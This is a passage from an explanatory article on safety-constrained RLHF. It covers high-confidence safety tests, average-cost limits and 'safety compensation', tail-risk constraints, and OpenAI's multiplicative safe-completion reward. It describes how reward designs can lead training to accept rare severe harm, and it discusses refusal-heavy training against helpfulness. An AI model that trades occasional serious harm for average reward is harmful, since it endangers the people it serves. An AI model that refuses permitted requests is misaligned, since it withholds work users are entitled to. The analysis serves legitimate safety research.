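If the candidate fails, the method returns "No Solution Found". The developer then decides what to do, and may go back to the base model, though a candidate that narrowly fails the test may be far less harmful than the base model. The developer can't keep training and testing new candidates until one passes, because if ten unsafe candidates each have a 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one does is 65%, even with fresh test prompts each time.

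### What the guarantee covers

According to the theorem, the method has at most a δ chance of returning a model whose true average cost is above τ. The proof is that such a model can pass only if the bound U falls below its true average cost, and the t-test limits the chance of that to δ.

A returned model can still have less than a 90% chance of meeting the limit. If training produced only unsafe candidates, the method would reject at least 90% of them, but every model it did return would be unsafe. A method that always returned "No Solution Found" would also satisfy the theorem, which counts that outcome as safe.

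The t-test assumes that the sample average follows a normal distribution. This is usually a good approximation with thousands of prompts, but a poor one if a few very rare responses have enormous costs, because the sample may contain none of them. Chittepu and colleagues give an alternative based on Hoeffding's inequality, which requires only that costs stay within a known range. For costs between −20 and 20 and 4,000 test prompts, it adds 0.68 to the average, compared with 0.20 for the t-test. Both methods assume that test prompts are independent and come from the same distribution as users' prompts. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the second assumption may fail as language changes or as users learn to rephrase harmful requests.

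In the main experiment on the guarantee, they ran the method 30 times on a small Qwen model, with δ = 0.1 and 1,000 training prompts resampled each time. It never returned an unsafe model. Thirty safe results are just enough to put the failure rate below 10% with 95% confidence, if the runs are independent. But every candidate passed the safety test, so the experiment doesn't show whether the test would reject an unsafe one. The models may have been safe mostly because training used a wide safety margin.

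They also compared High-Confidence RLHF with Safe RLHF at five limits, using one run of each on Llama 3.2 3B. Both met limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only High-Confidence RLHF met −9 and −12. GPT-4o mini then compared the two methods' responses to 100 prompts. For harmlessness, it preferred High-Confidence RLHF on 46% of prompts and Safe RLHF on 29%. For helpfulness, it preferred High-Confidence RLHF on 55% and Safe RLHF on 30%. A stricter limit can't raise the maximum helpfulness a policy could reach, so the gain in helpfulness must come from something else, such as more effective training.

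The guarantee covers only sampling error in the measured cost. If the cost model wrongly gives a dangerous answer a cost of −2, more test prompts will only make the wrong average more precise. The guarantee also doesn't help if the limit is badly chosen.

Chittepu and colleagues trained the cost model in these experiments on comparisons alone, without the safety labels that set the zero point in Safe RLHF. A certificate that average cost is below zero therefore means little until someone has checked what level of harm a cost of zero corresponds to.

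### Rare harm within an average limit

Even a perfectly measured average can meet the limit when some responses are seriously harmful. If 99 responses have a harm score of −5 and one has a score of 400, where higher is worse, the average is −0.95, which meets a limit of zero. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation", because very safe responses make up for harmful ones. In one of the paper's experiments, the starting model already met the average limit although nearly half of its responses were harmful. Training with an average limit did not make it safer.

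To fix this, they replace each cost with max(C, 0), so a safe response earns no credit for being even safer. The algorithm trains on helpfulness alone when a response is safe, and on a weighted sum of helpfulness and cost when it is harmful. The multiplier never falls, and it stops rising at a cap that the developer chooses. This cap determines the largest weight that safety can have on harmful responses.

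The table shows their results for Alpaca-7B. The cost model that guided training also measured the cost and the share of harmful responses.

| Model | Average cost | Harmful responses | Change in average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 6.24 | 56.0% | – |
| Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 9.4% | −0.71 |
| Peng and colleagues' method | −13.85 | 3.9% | +1.01 |

Safe RLHF's average cost was far below zero, yet almost one response in ten was still harmful. When GPT-4 judged responses to a partly different set of prompts, it rated only 51% of Safe RLHF's responses and 72% of the new method's as safe. The different prompts may explain part of the gap between GPT-4's ratings and the cost model's, but the cost model may also have been too lenient.

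In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) limit the whole distribution of costs. They sort the costs of responses from the new model and from the reference model, compare the two lists rank by rank, and require a minimum total improvement. The developer can give more weight to higher costs. One version counts only the worst cases, as conditional value at risk does.

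With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, this tail-focused version gave safe responses 97% of the time, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF. Its responses were less helpful and had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF's, but their cost in the worst cases was lower. The version that weighted all ranks equally did no better than Safe RLHF, at 92%. Its requirement counts only the ranks that improve, so a large improvement in ordinary responses could satisfy it even if the worst responses got worse. The researchers report that this problem typically fades during training.

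The developer still has to decide how much the worst cases matter and how large an improvement to require. These choices also determine how much weight rare severe harms get relative to common mild ones.

### Multiplying safety by helpfulness

The safe-completion training that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 uses the product h·s as its reward, where the helpfulness score h and the safety score s are both between 0 and 1. It has no explicit weight or limit.

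A small change in the scores changes this product by h·(change in s) + s·(change in h). The effective weight on safety is therefore h/(h + s), which, unlike a fixed weight, varies from response to response. It is 0.83 for the full answer about cleaners, 0.43 for the limited answer and 0.09 for the refusal. A helpful but dangerous response gains most from becoming safer, while a safe but useless one gains most from becoming more helpful.

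A safety score of zero acts like a limit, but the product is also zero for a refusal with no helpfulness. For the request about a nerve agent, a bare refusal and full instructions would both score zero, and a vague answer with 0.4 for both safety and helpfulness would score highest, at 0.16. Yuan and colleagues avoid this by counting indirect helpfulness, such as explaining a refusal and offering safe alternatives. A refusal given 0.3 for this would outscore the vague answer.

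The product protects less against rare harm than it might seem to, because the reward can't fall below zero and so a severe violation lowers it no more than a useless answer does. Suppose one approach answers 99 prompts perfectly and commits a severe violation on the hundredth, and the model can't tell which prompt that is. This approach earns an average reward of 0.99. A more careful approach that is always safe but scores 0.95 for helpfulness averages 0.95, so training favours the first.

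The balance between safety and helpfulness depends largely on the written policies that define the safety score. OpenAI's earlier policy on illicit behaviour required the model to refuse if the prompt sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing. The new policy prohibits responses that would materially lower the barrier to harm, so the model may describe common methods of car theft in general terms but not give usable detail. If the user states an intention to cause harm, the model should refuse to give even general information.

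Yuan and colleagues illustrate the change with two prompts that ask for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material. OpenAI's o3, which had learned when to refuse, answered the one worded as an engineering question but refused the blunter one. GPT-5 withheld the details even for the engineering question, but pointed to safety standards and offered to draft a list of questions for the supplier.

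They tested the training on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. In production, GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on prompts with unclear intent and 10 points on malicious ones. GPT-5 also differed from o3 in many other ways, so the controlled pair of models mentioned earlier is better evidence. Among safe responses to malicious prompts, the safe-completion version scored more than 1 point higher for helpfulness on a 4-point scale. Human reviewers of 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour rated 90% of its responses safe, compared with 87% for the version trained to refuse. The reviewers found its response more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained version's 30%.

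Failures also became less severe. On 620 prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. However, the controlled models' safety fell slightly on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour.

These results don't isolate the effect of multiplying the two scores. The safe-completion version's earlier training also used different example answers, and Yuan and colleagues report no comparison with a weighted sum of the same scores.

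### What developers disclose

OpenAI's later documents describe results more than method. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) plots how safely each model handles harmful requests against how helpful it is on legitimate ones. GPT-6 Astra does better on both than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5. The card's sections on training and safe completions disclose no reward formula, weight or numerical limit, so it isn't clear whether OpenAI still multiplies the scores. Readers can't infer the weight from the chart either, because a model that does better on both measures counts as an improvement at every w.

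The card does disclose that the balance depends on the user. The safety policies set stricter thresholds for users OpenAI believes are under 18, on subjects such as eating disorders and age-restricted goods. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the company trained the model to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. Neither document gives the size of these adjustments.

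Yuan and colleagues cite the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, for Anthropic's approach. They say Anthropic preferred responses that both complied with its policies and were more helpful, which balances the two qualities without an explicit formula.

### Harms that helpfulness should not buy

The case for limits is strongest for harms such as helping someone make a nerve agent, which no amount of convenience to other users should justify. In a weighted sum, however, a large enough gain in helpfulness can outweigh any finite loss of safety.

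A weight can rule out a dangerous response if the response's safety score is low enough. If help with a nerve agent scored −100, even w = 0.1 would be enough. But preference comparisons don't produce scores like that, because they reflect how widely labellers agree, not how severe the harm would be. A limit on each response doesn't need such scores, only a judgement of whether the response is acceptable. A limit on average cost does need them, since the average depends on the size of every cost. It also lets the model accept harm in exchange for helpfulness as long as the average stays within the limit.

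For graded harms, such as mildly careless advice, a strict limit on each response is too crude, and a weight is more sensible. With a minimum safety score of 0.8, the limited answer about cleaners just qualifies. If it scored 0.79, the model would have to refuse, losing 0.5 in helpfulness to avoid a shortfall of 0.01. Above the minimum, extra safety doesn't count, so a response that scores 0.81 for safety beats a slightly less helpful one that scores 0.99.

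A developer can combine limits and weights by setting limits on a few severe categories of harm and using a weight for everything else. The developer then has to decide which harms get a limit, and people who disagree about w may disagree about that too.

Training can't make a limit absolute. Under a KL penalty with finite scores, the best policy gives some probability to every response the reference model could produce, so the developer has to accept some rate of violations. A separate check on finished responses can enforce a limit more directly, though it will also make mistakes. OpenAI uses safeguards of this general kind, including classifiers, alongside GPT-6 Astra's training.
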